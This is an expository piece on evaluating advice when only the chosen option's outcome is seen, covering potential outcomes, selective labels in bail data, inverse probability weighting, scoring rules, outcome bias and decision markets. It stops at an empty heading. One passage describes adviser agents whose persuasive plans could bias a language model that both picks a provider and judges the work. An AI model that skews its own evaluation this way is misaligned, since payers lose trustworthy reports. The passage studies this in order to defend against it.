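# Evaluating recommendations when only the chosen action's outcome is observed

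## Why a decision shows only one result

Judging a recommendation means comparing the recommended option with the alternatives, which is hard because the decision maker sees only the result of the option they choose. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy and asks an expert for advice. The expert puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, so the company builds solar. A few years later, the company can see from its accounts whether solar made a profit, but it will never find out what wind would have earned.

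Even the solar plant's own result is weak evidence of whether the expert's advice was right. If the plant loses money, the expert may still have been right, since a 2/3 chance of profit leaves a 1/3 chance of loss, and wind looked worse. If the plant makes money, wind might have made more. The adviser can be a person, a market or an AI system, and the decision maker is whoever receives the advice and takes one option.

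After some decisions, a person can work out what the other choice would have led to. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) borrows a parable about a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Her choice doesn't affect the rain, so by evening she can work out how both options would have gone. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2025) notes that a small investor is in nearly the same position, because her trades barely move the market and the price series shows what the shares she passed over would have returned. A physician who prescribes a drug can't make this comparison, because the prescription affects the patient's health and only the outcome under that prescription is observed.

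### Potential outcomes and policies

Statisticians deal with this by defining a result for every option, including the options that nobody took. For a given case, the *potential outcome* $Y(a)$ is the result that option $a$ would produce. The company has two potential outcomes, $Y(\text{solar})$ and $Y(\text{wind})$. If it takes option $A$, it sees the result $Y = Y(A)$, and the other is missing. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Because nobody can observe two potential outcomes on the same unit, the effect of one option relative to another, here $Y(\text{solar}) - Y(\text{wind})$, can't be observed either.

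In one of Holland's examples, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. The student can take the June test after that programme or after the standard one, but not after both. A light switch has the same problem, though it is less obvious, because a person can only observe the light with the switch on and with it off at different moments. If the light had been going on and off by itself beforehand, the person could not tell what flicking the switch had done.

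The light switch is a homely case of what Holland called the scientific solution, which is to assume that a unit behaves the same way each time. His statistical solution gives up on the single unit and asks about averages over a population. This works because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages:

$$E[Y(a) - Y(b)] = E[Y(a)] - E[Y(b)].$$

One group of cases can supply the first average and another group the second. How cases end up in each group then matters a great deal, so experimenters assign them at random. Holland stressed that both solutions rest on untestable assumptions. A company that will build only one plant has no population to average over, so the statistical solution helps it little unless it can find similar cases.

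Once averages are the target, the thing to judge is a rule more than a single piece of advice. Let $X$ stand for what the decision maker knows about a case before choosing, say the wind speed and hours of sunshine at a site. A *policy* $\pi$ gives, for each kind of case $x$, the probability $\pi(a \mid x)$ of taking each option. "Build wind where the mean wind speed exceeds seven metres per second, otherwise solar" is a policy whose probabilities are all zero or one. An adviser amounts to a policy too, if the decision maker would always do as the adviser recommends. The *policy value* is the average outcome if the policy governed every case:

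$$V(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid X)\, Y(a)\Big].$$

Asking how good an adviser is then means asking for $V(\pi)$, usually in comparison with the value of whatever the decision maker does already.

The data for evaluating a new policy mostly come from decisions made under a different one. The *choice probability* $p(a \mid x)$ is the probability that past decision makers took option $a$ in a case of kind $x$, given what they knew then. *Overlap* is the condition that $p(a \mid x)$ is above zero wherever $\pi(a \mid x)$ is, so that every option the new policy might take in a given kind of case had some chance of being taken in the data. If past managers never built wind on a calm site, for example, their records contain nothing about wind on calm sites. Liu and colleagues state a stricter version, in which every option has a probability above some fixed minimum in every kind of case that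 occurs, but the weaker condition is enough for judging one particular policy.

### Outcomes that nobody records

Bail decisions in American courts are the standard example of this problem in real data. Shortly after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, and an algorithm that predicts flight or further crime could advise on that decision. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) analyzes 554,689 cases from New York City. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants. Of these, 15.2% failed to appear in court and 25.8% were re-arrested before the case ended. The data have no comparable outcomes for the remaining 146,000 or so, because a defendant in jail cannot skip a hearing or commit a crime on the street. As a result, no one can observe whether the judge had good reason to hold him.

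Researchers use the term *selective labels* when an earlier decision determines whether anyone records the outcome of interest ("label" is the machine-learning word for a recorded outcome). The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and four colleagues, who point out that the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of the population. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on these cases makes predictions that hold for people whom a human has already judged suitable, even though the question was about everyone.

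*Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017), which draws on another large set of bail cases, reports that 15% of defendants failed to appear when the judge released them without bail, and 9% when the judge set bail. The lower rate doesn't show that judges set bail for safer people, because the 9% is a share of all defendants with bail set, including those who stayed in jail (the paper's overall rate of 13% works out only on that reading). Only 45% of the defendants with bail set got out before trial, and about 20% of those (0.09 / 0.45) failed to appear.

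In lending and bail decisions, outcomes are missing only for people who were refused a loan or jailed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes this problem from his work advising a company on automating small loans. If a loan officer had approved an application that the AI system would have refused, the repayment record showed whether the borrower defaulted. If the officer had refused an application that the system would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record. For bail, Kleinberg and colleagues could say with confidence what would follow from jailing a defendant whom the judge had released, but had to work much harder to estimate what would follow from releasing one whom the judge had jailed. Recommendations stricter than past decisions are therefore fairly easy to check, but more lenient ones are harder, even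 though leniency may be what the decision maker hopes to gain from the advice.

Overlap fails completely when one group of people always receives the same decision. In New Hampshire, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, the law can make a defendant ineligible for release after an arrest for murder or for an alleged breach of a domestic violence order. If courts never release such defendants, past cases can't show what they would do after release. Analysts can guess from the outcomes of similar people, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method of doing so depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

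### Weighting the results that somebody did see

Where overlap holds, past decisions contain more information than they seem to. Suppose a decision maker takes a certain option in 10% of cases, picked at random, and it succeeds in 60% of those. Successes with that option then make up only 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 of all cases. Dividing by the choice probability gives

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1} = 0.6,$$

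which is the success rate the decision maker could expect from taking the option every time. Each success counts for ten cases: its own, and nine others in which the decision maker did something else. This is *inverse probability weighting*.

A plain average over the cases with that option would also have given 0.6. The division becomes necessary when the choice probability varies from one kind of case to another. For example, suppose a physician has 1,000 mild and 1,000 severe patients, and gives a drug to half of the mild ones and a tenth of the severe ones, chosen at random within each group. Of those who take it, 400 of the 500 mild patients and 40 of the 100 severe patients recover. The plain average, 440 out of 600 or 73%, is too high an estimate for all patients because the physician gave the drug mostly to mild ones. Weighting counts each mild recovery twice (1 / 0.5) and each severe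 recovery ten times (1 / 0.1). That makes 800 + 400 = 1,200 recoveries among 2,000 patients, or 60%, the rate to expect if everybody took the drug.

This calculation depends on the patients having been chosen by lot. Andrews and Oster (2017) note in *Weighting for External Validity* that reweighting a sample solves the problem when the sample differs from the population only in observed variables. If the physician had picked the severe patients who looked strong, without recording how they looked, the weights would correct for severity but not for how strong the patients looked. Judges likewise see a defendant's demeanour and clothes, which court files don't record. Large weights also magnify the effect of chance. Ten more recoveries among the severe patients would have raised the estimate from 60% to 65%. Where overlap fails, the formula requires dividing by zero. How large these errors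 get in practice, and which estimators reduce them, are questions for the analysis of past decisions.

### Paying for an honest forecast

Many advisers forecast what each option would bring and leave the choice to the decision maker. They should have a reason to report what they believe, and a *proper scoring rule* supplies one. It is a payment that depends on the forecast and on what then happens. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting their true belief. The rule is *strictly* proper if no other report does as well. Chen and colleagues give the example of a flat fee of five dollars, which is proper but useless because it pays the same whether the forecaster lies or tells the truth.

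The standard strictly proper rule is the quadratic score. If the adviser reports probabilities $r$ and outcome $\omega$ occurs, the score is

$$S(r, \omega) = 2\,r(\omega) - \sum_{\omega'} r(\omega')^2.$$

Suppose an adviser believes that a project has a 60% chance of success. An honest report of 0.6 earns 1.2 − 0.52 = 0.68 if the project succeeds and 0.8 − 0.52 = 0.28 if it fails, so the adviser expects 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.52. A report of 0.9 would earn 0.98 on success but −0.62 on failure, for an expected 0.34. An overly cautious report of 0.5 would earn an expected 0.50, a smaller loss because it is closer to the adviser's belief. The expected loss from misreporting is the sum, over success and failure, of the squared differences between the reported and believed probabilities, which is zero only for the honest report.

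A more obvious rule, paying the adviser the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred, would fail. An adviser who believes an outcome is 60% likely could always raise their expected payment by reporting a higher probability, so they would do best to claim certainty.

Forecasting tournaments use strictly proper scoring rules. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The original Brier score is one minus the quadratic score, so lower is better. The logarithmic score has no lower bound, so a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. These rules all assume that the forecaster wants only the best expected score. They also assume that the outcome will be observed whatever the forecast was, as it is with weather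 but not with the company's two power plants.

### Three difficulties with three remedies

The missing outcome is one difficulty, and it would remain even if every adviser were honest. The lending system that D'Amour describes earned no fee, and it influenced nobody because the company only ran it on old applications. Still, nobody could tell from the records whether the extra applicants it would have approved would have repaid their loans. The remedies are statistical: choosing actions at random, weighting the observed cases, comparing similar cases, or openly stating an assumption about the unseen outcomes.

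An adviser paid by results also has a motive to steer the decision towards whichever option will make the forecast look good. Chen and colleagues show this with the solar and wind company. Suppose an earlier forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance, and the company pays the expert, by the quadratic score, for any improvement on it. The expert agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a 1/3 chance. If the expert says so, the company builds wind, and the expert expects no payment because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert also claims that wind is certain to fail, the company builds solar, and the expert expects 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The company then makes what the expert privately considers the worse investment, and it can't test the false claim about wind because it never builds wind.

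This expert has no stake in either technology. The payment alone creates the motive to lie, because half of the forecast goes unscored. If the company could see both results and pay on both, lying about wind would lower the expert's expected payment by 0.32, more than the 2/9 (about 0.22) gained by correcting the solar forecast, while an honest expert would keep the whole 2/9. Better statistics on past decisions can accurately show how well steered advice turned out, but they do not remove the motive. To remove it, the company has to change the payment or the way it chooses. Chen and colleagues prove that when experts forecast every option, strict incentives for honesty require the company to leave each option some chance of being chosen.

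Advice can also alter the outcome directly. The notation $Y(a)$ assumes that an option produces the same result however the decision maker chose it. D'Amour, discussing a framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues, calls this assumption "single-blind". Suppose the company announces that a respected expert picked solar, and a bank lends on easier terms because of the announcement. Solar with the announcement and solar without it are then different investments with different returns. Paying the expert for honesty would not solve this problem, because the expert may already be sincere. Seeing both plants' accounts would not solve it either, because the solar figures would already include the cheap loan. To measure the effect of the advice itself, someone has to vary the advice while holding the option fixed, for instance by building solar at several sites and announcing the expert's verdict at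 only some of them.

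## Deciding what to score and what to record beforehand

People who ask whether an adviser is good may want to know whether the adviser's forecasts for each option were accurate, whether the recommended option was better than some named alternative, what they would get by always following the adviser, or what changes when a decision maker sees the advice. An adviser can do well on one of these four questions and badly on another.

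At a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge either releases an arrestee on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demands cash bail. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the risk that the arrestee will miss court or commit a new crime, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a trial in which the judge saw the recommendation in a random subset of cases. It counts a decision as wrong if the judge demanded cash from someone who would have behaved on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved. Showing the recommendation did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. Always following it would have tended to do worse, largely by demanding cash from more people who would have behaved anyway. A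 county that read only the first result might think the formula could replace the judge without making decisions worse.

### What data each question needs

To check accuracy, an evaluator needs forecasts recorded beforehand and the results of the options taken. This leaves the forecasts for untaken options unchecked. Accuracy is also weak evidence of usefulness. Liu and colleagues point out that a tool with perfect predictions changes nothing if decision makers ignore it, while a weak tool could help by making their decisions more consistent.

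To compare the recommended option with an alternative, the evaluator needs results from similar cases under both, ideally with the option chosen at random. The evaluator has to name the alternative, because a 60% success rate is better than 50% but worse than 70%. Doing nothing is often the wrong comparison, because an office without a predictive model would usually sort its applicants by hand-written priority rules. Liu and colleagues, following Johnson and Zhang, call this the "bureaucratic counterfactual".

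Estimating the value of always following the adviser requires the recommendation in every case, including those where the decision maker never saw it or ignored it. It also requires overlap. Among the 943 Dane County cases in which the judge did not see the PSA's recommendation, there were 89 in which the PSA favoured a signature bond and the judge demanded cash. Nobody knows how those 89 people would have behaved on a signature bond, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only put upper and lower limits on how the PSA alone would have compared with the judge.

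Measuring the effect of showing the advice requires randomizing when the judge sees it, but not randomizing the judge's decisions. Suppose that 60% of all arrestees get a signature bond and behave when the judge works alone, and 57% do when the judge sees the advice. The share who *would* behave on a signature bond is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups on average. The advice must therefore have led to needless cash bail for an extra 3% of arrestees. This comparison gives the difference between the two groups' total error rates, even though neither rate is known. The argument relies on the single-blind assumption, which fails if, for instance, the judge tells arrestees about the advice and they behave differently as a result.

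### Why a good result is weak evidence of good advice

Suppose adviser A picks options that succeed 60% of the time and adviser B picks options that succeed 50% of the time. Each advises on ten separate decisions of similar difficulty. The chance that B has at least as many successes as A is

$$P(B \ge A) = \sum_{k=0}^{10} P(A = k)\, P(B \ge k) = 0.408.$$

For example, A has six successes with probability 0.251, and B has six or more with probability 0.377, so that term adds 0.095. B finishes ahead 24.8% of the time and ties 16.0% of the time. Someone who hired the adviser with the better record, and tossed a coin after a tie, would hire the worse one about a third of the time. Even with a hundred decisions each, B would do at least as well as A about 9% of the time, which is one reason trials of advice need many cases.

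An evaluator can learn almost nothing from a single result. If the evaluator thinks an adviser is equally likely to be of A's quality or B's, one success raises the probability that the adviser is of A's quality from 50% to 55% (0.6 / 1.1). Seven successes in ten raise it only to 65%.

People give results much more weight than this. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether a result sways people who already know everything relevant that the decision maker knew. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician went ahead. The students gave this decision a mean rating of 0.85 when the operation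 succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, they rated the successful version 0.70 higher on average. Seven of the eight students who were asked whether outcomes ought to count said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

A second experiment, with 41 people, tested one explanation, which was that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. The results gave some support to this explanation when a physician had decided on surgery, but none when the patient had.

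In the third experiment, Baron and Hershey told people what the untaken option would have brought. Forty people rated choices between gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man could take a certain $200 or an 80% chance of $300. When he gambled, raters gave him 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they gave him 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Seeing the untaken option's result would therefore not remove outcome bias, because that result also influences people's ratings.

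In the fourth experiment, 29 people also predicted the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. Their predictions were 3.4 points higher after good outcomes, even though the analysis left out anyone who thought outcomes should count. In the fifth, 111 students said whether they would let a fellow student choose card decks for them, with a prize for drawing a red card. In one version, the fellow student drew a black card from a deck of unknown composition, sensibly switched to an ordinary deck, and lost again. Twelve students became less willing to let this person choose, and three became more willing. In another version, the fellow student won with the unknown deck, switched away from it for no good reason, and won again. Thirteen students became more willing, and one became less willing.

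The original samples were small, but the main effect has been replicated. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) showed 692 people online one version each of the bypass case. The mean rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Only 44 participants said that outcomes should not count, and they too rated the successful decision higher (1.71 against 0.96). Most of the others thought that outcomes *should* count, so their ratings seem to reflect a standard they would defend more than a lapse. An adviser who expects to be judged this way has reason to adjust the advice to suit the evaluators.

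Baron and Hershey accept that results are sometimes relevant. An evaluator who doesn't know what the decision maker knew can reasonably take a disaster as a hint that somebody ignored a warning. Results also help people estimate probabilities for similar decisions later. The less an evaluator knows about the circumstances of a decision, the more they have to rely on its result, which is a good reason to record those circumstances when the decision is made.

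### The record to make before the result

For the company choosing between solar and wind, the record would contain six items.

- The options considered, including building nothing. Without this list, an evaluator can choose the comparison afterwards. A solar plant that returns 4% looks good beside a failed wind farm and poor beside a bank deposit.
- The expert's forecast for each option. Memory is a poor substitute. Baron and Hershey cite experiments by Fischhoff in which people who knew how something had turned out gave that outcome a higher probability than people who didn't know, even when they tried to answer as if they didn't.
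- The choice probabilities. If the company draws lots with a 90% chance of solar, it should write down 0.9 and 0.1, the numbers that inverse probability weighting needs. If it was always going to build solar, it should write 1 and 0, which warns later analysts that there is no overlap.
- The information available at the time. Liu and colleagues criticize studies that count it as a mistake whenever a person overrides a model and turns out wrong. The person may have had the better odds and been unlucky. Analysts also need this information to find comparable cases.
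- The advice itself and whether the decision maker followed it, preferably with the choice they would have made unaided. Agreement alone proves little. In Dane County, the judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it, but also in 69.9% of cases when the judge did not.
- The outcome measure and the date on which somebody will read it. "Profit" could mean the third year's accounts or the return over twenty years, and without a date an evaluator can wait until the figures look right. The measure also has to capture what the decision maker cares about. Liu and colleagues describe a health-care algorithm that appeared equally accurate for Black and white patients when evaluators used costs as the measure of need. Black patients had lower costs at the same level of need, and more direct measures of need exposed large disparities.

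### Who may write the outcome label

Advisers who can influence whoever applies the outcome measure can influence their own scores. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, gives the example of a customer who wants to move a working software system and invites plans from providers on a marketplace of AI agents. One language model could read the plans, choose a provider, judge whether the job succeeded and set the payment. A persuasive plan might then win the contract and also bias the model's judgement of the work. Della Penna's solution, *settlement factorization*, lets an adviser's report influence the decision but not the evaluation that determines that adviser's pay.

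The paper compares two outcome labels. The *reference label* comes from a process that the adviser's report cannot directly affect once the decision is fixed. The *operational label* comes from the process the payer actually uses. With the decision held fixed, the probability of any result differs between the two labels by at most the leakage $\varepsilon$, whatever the adviser reports. If the reference process would record success 50% of the time and the actual process records it 55% of the time, the difference is 0.05. The sensitivity $L$ limits how much the adviser's expected payment can change per unit of that difference. For a payment with a fixed minimum and maximum, $L$ can be the maximum minus the minimum.

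Let $\Gamma^\circ$ be the amount by which an honest report beats a given dishonest one in expected payment under the reference label, and $\Gamma$ the same amount under the operational label. If the adviser cares only about the payment, Della Penna proves that

$$\Gamma \ge \Gamma^\circ - 2L\varepsilon.$$

Suppose the fee ranges from $0 to $1,000, so $L$ is $1,000, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. Leakage can then reduce honesty's advantage over lying by up to 2 × 1,000 × 0.05 = $100. If honesty was worth $150 more than the best lie under the reference label, it is still worth at least $50 more, but if it was worth only $80 more, lying may now be worth more.

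The factor of two arises because leakage can both lower the payment for honesty and raise the payment for lying. Suppose an adviser earns $1,000 for correctly calling success or failure on a project with even chances of success. Either call should earn $500 on average. If the evaluator records success 55% of the time whatever the adviser reports, calling success earns $550 and calling failure earns $450, a gap of the full $100. Here the adviser panders to the evaluator's bias, which $\varepsilon$ counts even though the report has not influenced the label. If the evaluator instead records success 55% of the time only when the adviser calls success, and 50% otherwise, the gap is $50.

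Paying more doesn't solve this, because doubling the fee doubles both the reward for honesty and the possible loss from leakage. A larger fee can, however, help outweigh an outside interest, such as the adviser's wish to win the contract. Random audits do help. If the payer uses the reference label in a randomly chosen half of cases, the leakage halves and the possible loss falls to $50, provided that the report cannot affect which cases the payer audits. The bound doesn't limit the loss under an uncapped logarithmic score, because that score has no finite $L$.

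The label could come from hidden tests, a later audit or other advisers' reports, though other advisers may collude. Using separate language model calls for the decision and the evaluation doesn't prevent leakage if the evaluating call still receives the adviser's report, or a scoring guide that the report can change. A payer can test for leakage by varying the report while holding the decision fixed, but this test can't prove that there is very little leakage. The paper proposes such experiments but doesn't report any, so the 0.05 above is only an illustration.

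A clean label also doesn't show what would have happened under the option not taken. If the company always follows the recommendation, the adviser's report still determines which result gets labeled, solar's or wind's. Leakage excludes this effect because it compares labels with the decision held fixed.

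## Scoring an adviser's forecasts for every option

Scoring only the forecast for the option the decision maker takes is a flawed way to pay an expert who forecasts several options, though it is the obvious one. Hanson suggested it in 1999, when he proposed decision markets, in which people bet on the result of each option and the organizer cancels all bets on untaken options. Chen and colleagues use the solar and wind company to show why this method fails.

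The standing forecast there is 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, and the expert disagrees only about solar, putting its chance of profit at 1/3. The payment is the new forecast's quadratic score minus the old one's. The old solar forecast scores 7/9 if solar makes a profit and 1/9 if it makes a loss. A forecast of 1/3 swaps these two scores, so the expert who corrects the forecast loses 2/3 if solar makes a profit and gains 2/3 if it makes a loss. The expert thinks a loss is twice as likely, so the correction is worth

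$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(-\tfrac{2}{3}\right) + \tfrac{2}{3}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right) = \tfrac{2}{9},$$

but only if the company builds solar. Honesty leads it to build wind and so earns 0, which is why the expert does better by also calling wind hopeless.

The expert could also get the company to build solar with a smaller, less suspicious lie, by putting wind's chance just below 1/3. Both lies get a score of 2/9, because nobody scores the wind forecast.

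The problem arises even without a standing forecast. Suppose the company pays a single expert the plain quadratic score for whichever plant it builds. An expert who honestly reports a chance $q$ expects a score of $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is lowest at $q = 1/2$ and rises as $q$ approaches 0 or 1. The expected score is 0.56 for solar, where $q = 1/3$, and 0.52 for wind, where $q = 2/5$. The expert would still prefer the company to build solar, because solar is more likely to lose money and its outcome is therefore easier to forecast than wind's, which is closer to even.

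### Why no fixed rule can work

A *decision rule* is the announced way of turning forecasts into a choice. "Build the plant with the better forecast" is a deterministic rule, because the same forecasts always lead to the same choice. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no deterministic rule has a strictly proper score, which means the company can't design a payment that makes honest forecasts for every option the expert's only best report.

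To see why, suppose two experts, Ana and Ben, both give solar a 2/3 chance of profit, but Ana gives wind 2/5 and Ben gives it 1/5. The company would build solar on either expert's forecasts. Since Ana and Ben agree about solar, they would agree on the expected payment for Ana's forecasts and on the expected payment for Ben's. A strictly proper score would have to make each expert expect more from their own forecasts than from the other's, which is impossible if they agree on both expected payments.

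This argument needs two sets of forecasts that lead to the same choice and differ only about the option not chosen. Every deterministic rule for two options has such a pair. Suppose no such pair led to solar. Then for each solar forecast, at most one wind forecast would lead to solar, and every other wind forecast would lead to wind. Two different solar forecasts could then be combined with a wind forecast that leads to wind in both cases, which gives two sets that lead to the same choice and differ only about solar.

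The theorem does not rule out weaker guarantees. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) describes scores that, even under a deterministic decision rule, give a single expert a strict incentive to be honest about the option the decision maker takes, though not about the others.

### Dividing the score by the choice probability

Ana and Ben's problem also arises under a random rule if some forecasts reduce an option's probability to zero. Experts who disagree only about that option would again expect the same payment from any given report. The rule therefore needs *full support*, meaning every option keeps a positive probability whatever the forecasts are. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) prove in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a decision market can have a strictly proper score if and only if its decision rule has full support.

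An expert can still gain more by lying than by being honest if the company chooses at random but keeps the ordinary score. Suppose the company builds the plant with the better forecast with probability 90% and the other with probability 10%. An honest expert has a 10% chance of being scored on the solar correction, for an expected gain of 0.1 × 2/9 = 0.02. Falsely claiming that wind is hopeless makes solar the favourite and raises that chance to 90%. The false forecast loses the expert 0.32 on average if the company builds wind, so the expected gain from lying is 0.9 × 2/9 − 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.17.

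The solution is to divide the score by the choice probability. If the company takes option $a$ with probability $p(a)$ and outcome $\omega$ follows, the *decision score* is

$$\frac{S(r_a, \omega)}{p(a)},$$

where $r_a$ is the expert's forecast for option $a$ and $S$ is any strictly proper score. Let $q_a$ be what the expert really believes about option $a$. The expected payment is

$$\sum_a p(a) \sum_\omega q_a(\omega)\, \frac{S(r_a, \omega)}{p(a)} = \sum_a \sum_\omega q_a(\omega)\, S(r_a, \omega).$$

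The choice probabilities cancel, so the expert's expected payment is the same as if the company built both plants and scored both forecasts. The expert therefore gains nothing by steering the choice and does best by forecasting honestly for each option. This is the same inverse probability weighting used for patients' recoveries, applied to a payment. If the company pays for improvement on a standing forecast, it divides the difference between the two forecasts' scores by the probability of the option it chose.

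Under the 90/10 rule, an honest expert now expects 0.1 × (2/9) / 0.1 = 2/9 from the solar correction. An expert who claims that wind is hopeless expects

$$0.9 \times \frac{2/9}{0.9} + 0.1 \times \frac{-0.32}{0.1} = \frac{2}{9} - 0.32 \approx -0.10.$$

The table gives the expected payment for honesty and for both lies. In all three cases the expert reports solar honestly at 1/3.

| Report on wind | Always build the favourite, ordinary score | 90/10 rule, ordinary score | 90/10 rule, decision score |
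|---|---|---|---|
| 2/5 (honest) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Just under 1/3 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.17 | −0.10 |

Honesty does best only in the last column, where it beats the smaller lie by less than 0.01. The penalty for a small error is small under the quadratic score, and here a small error is enough to change which plant the company favours. The company would also lose little from the lie, since the expert thinks the two plants' chances of profit differ by only 1/15.

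Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know that the assistant is more likely to mark some questions, they will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and dividing its mark by that chance. A student's expected mark is then the same as if the assistant had marked the whole exam.

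Other decision scores also work. One of them divides only the part of the quadratic score that depends on the result:

$$\frac{2\,r_a(\omega)}{p(a)} - \sum_b \sum_{\omega'} r_b(\omega')^2.$$

Chen and colleagues prove that every strictly proper decision score is the sum of two amounts. The first is fixed by the forecasts and can be zero. The second is an amount for the observed option and result, divided by the probability of choosing that option. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) derives scores for decisions from a broader theorem that also covers ways of allocating goods to people who might misstate what they want.

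### Large payments for unlikely options

Dividing by a small probability makes some payments very large. If solar is drawn under the 90/10 rule, the honest expert's gain or loss of 2/3 becomes 6.7, and under a 99/1 rule it becomes 67.

Suppose a point is worth $1,000. Under the 90/10 rule, the honest expert has a 90% chance of receiving nothing, a 1 in 15 chance of gaining $6,667 and a 1 in 30 chance of owing $6,667. Under the 99/1 rule, the chances of gaining or owing money are ten times smaller, and the sums are ten times larger, at $66,667. The expected payment is $222 under either rule. The company could reduce the payments by making a point worth less, but that would also reduce the reward for honesty. If it cut the $66,667 to $667, the honest expert would expect only $2.22.

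The company also learns little from such payments about how good the expert is. If it could build both plants, an honest expert would need about eight decisions like this one before the expected total payment matched its standard deviation. That rises to about 90 under the 90/10 rule and 900 under the 99/1 rule.

The decision maker faces this risk too. Chen and colleagues (2011) show that if a rule lets some option's probability fall arbitrarily close to zero, the decision maker might have to pay an unlimited amount. They also show how to find the smallest probability a budget allows for an option: take the largest payment for that option, before it is divided by the option's probability, and divide it by the budget. For the solar correction, that payment is $667, so a company that can afford $10,000 must give solar a probability of at least 6.7%, leaving up to 93.3% for wind. If the minimum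 probabilities for all the options add up to more than 100%, the budget is too small for any rule.

A decision maker can avoid huge payments by taking the worse-looking options more often. In one scheme from Chen and Kash, the decision maker takes each option with a probability proportional to its forecast chance of success. If the forecasts are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the expert gains $2(r_1 + r_2) - r_1^2 - r_2^2$ points after a success and loses $r_1^2 + r_2^2$ after a failure. The expert can never gain or lose more than two points, and a single expert does best by being honest. However, with forecasts of 1/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, the company would build solar 45% of the time.

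This rule lacks full support because it never chooses an option whose forecast is exactly zero. A single expert can still have a strict incentive to be honest under such a rule, because the decision maker chooses based on that expert's own report. Chen and colleagues doubt that this exception has much practical use. They prove that, under any strictly proper score for a single expert, a forecast that rules out an option can always be changed very slightly into one that rules out none.

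The scheme also fails when the decision maker pays several experts in turn for improving on the previous forecast. Suppose the standing forecasts are 0.8 and 0.7, and the next expert agrees with both. This expert can still earn 0.005 points, whether the chosen option succeeds or fails, by changing both forecasts to 0.75. The new forecasts are less accurate and no longer show which option is better. The decision score prevents this because it divides both the new and old scores by the probability with which the decision maker actually chose that option.

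### Whether the company will build the worse plant

Building the worse-looking plant 10% of the time only slightly lowers the company's chance of profit if the two plants have similar chances of making one. If the expert is right, always building wind gives a 40% chance of profit, while building wind 90% of the time and solar 10% of the time gives 39.3%. Both are better than the 33.3% chance the company would have if it were deceived into building solar. But if the forecasts were 90% and 10%, the same rule would cut the chance of profit from 90% to 82%.

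The company also has to follow the result of the draw. By the time of the draw, it has already heard the expert's honest opinion, and it gains nothing on this decision by building a plant it believes to be worse. Chen and colleagues describe a project manager who would sometimes have to hire the slower of two software developers. They call this "simply not credible behavior" and expect that decision markets will need a more believable mechanism before anyone uses them in practice.

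An expert who doubts that the company will follow the draw again has a reason to lie. Suppose the company announces a 90/10 rule, but the expert thinks it will ignore any draw that picks the worse-looking plant and will still divide the score by the announced probability. An honest expert then expects a score of 0, because the company will certainly build wind. An expert who lies to make solar the favourite expects (2/9) / 0.9 ≈ 0.25. Putting wind's chance just under 1/3 gives a higher expected score than honesty unless the expert is at least about 97% sure that the company would follow an unwelcome draw.

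The expert doesn't need to know the exact probabilities, because they cancel out of the expected payment. The expert only has to trust that every option has a chance and that the company will calculate the payment correctly. Chen and colleagues point out that the decision maker can look at the final forecasts before setting the probabilities, as long as every option gets some chance and the score uses the same probabilities as the draw. A company could choose 60/40 when two plants look similar and 99/1 when one looks terrible.

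A website that tests thousands of advertisements could earn this trust more easily than the power company, because it loses little from each bad draw and experts can check whether it followed earlier draws. The draws would also provide evidence about options it would otherwise never try. A company building its only power plant has no such record and much more to lose. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to reward honesty without random choice, including the method in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023).

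### Experts who care about more than the expected payment

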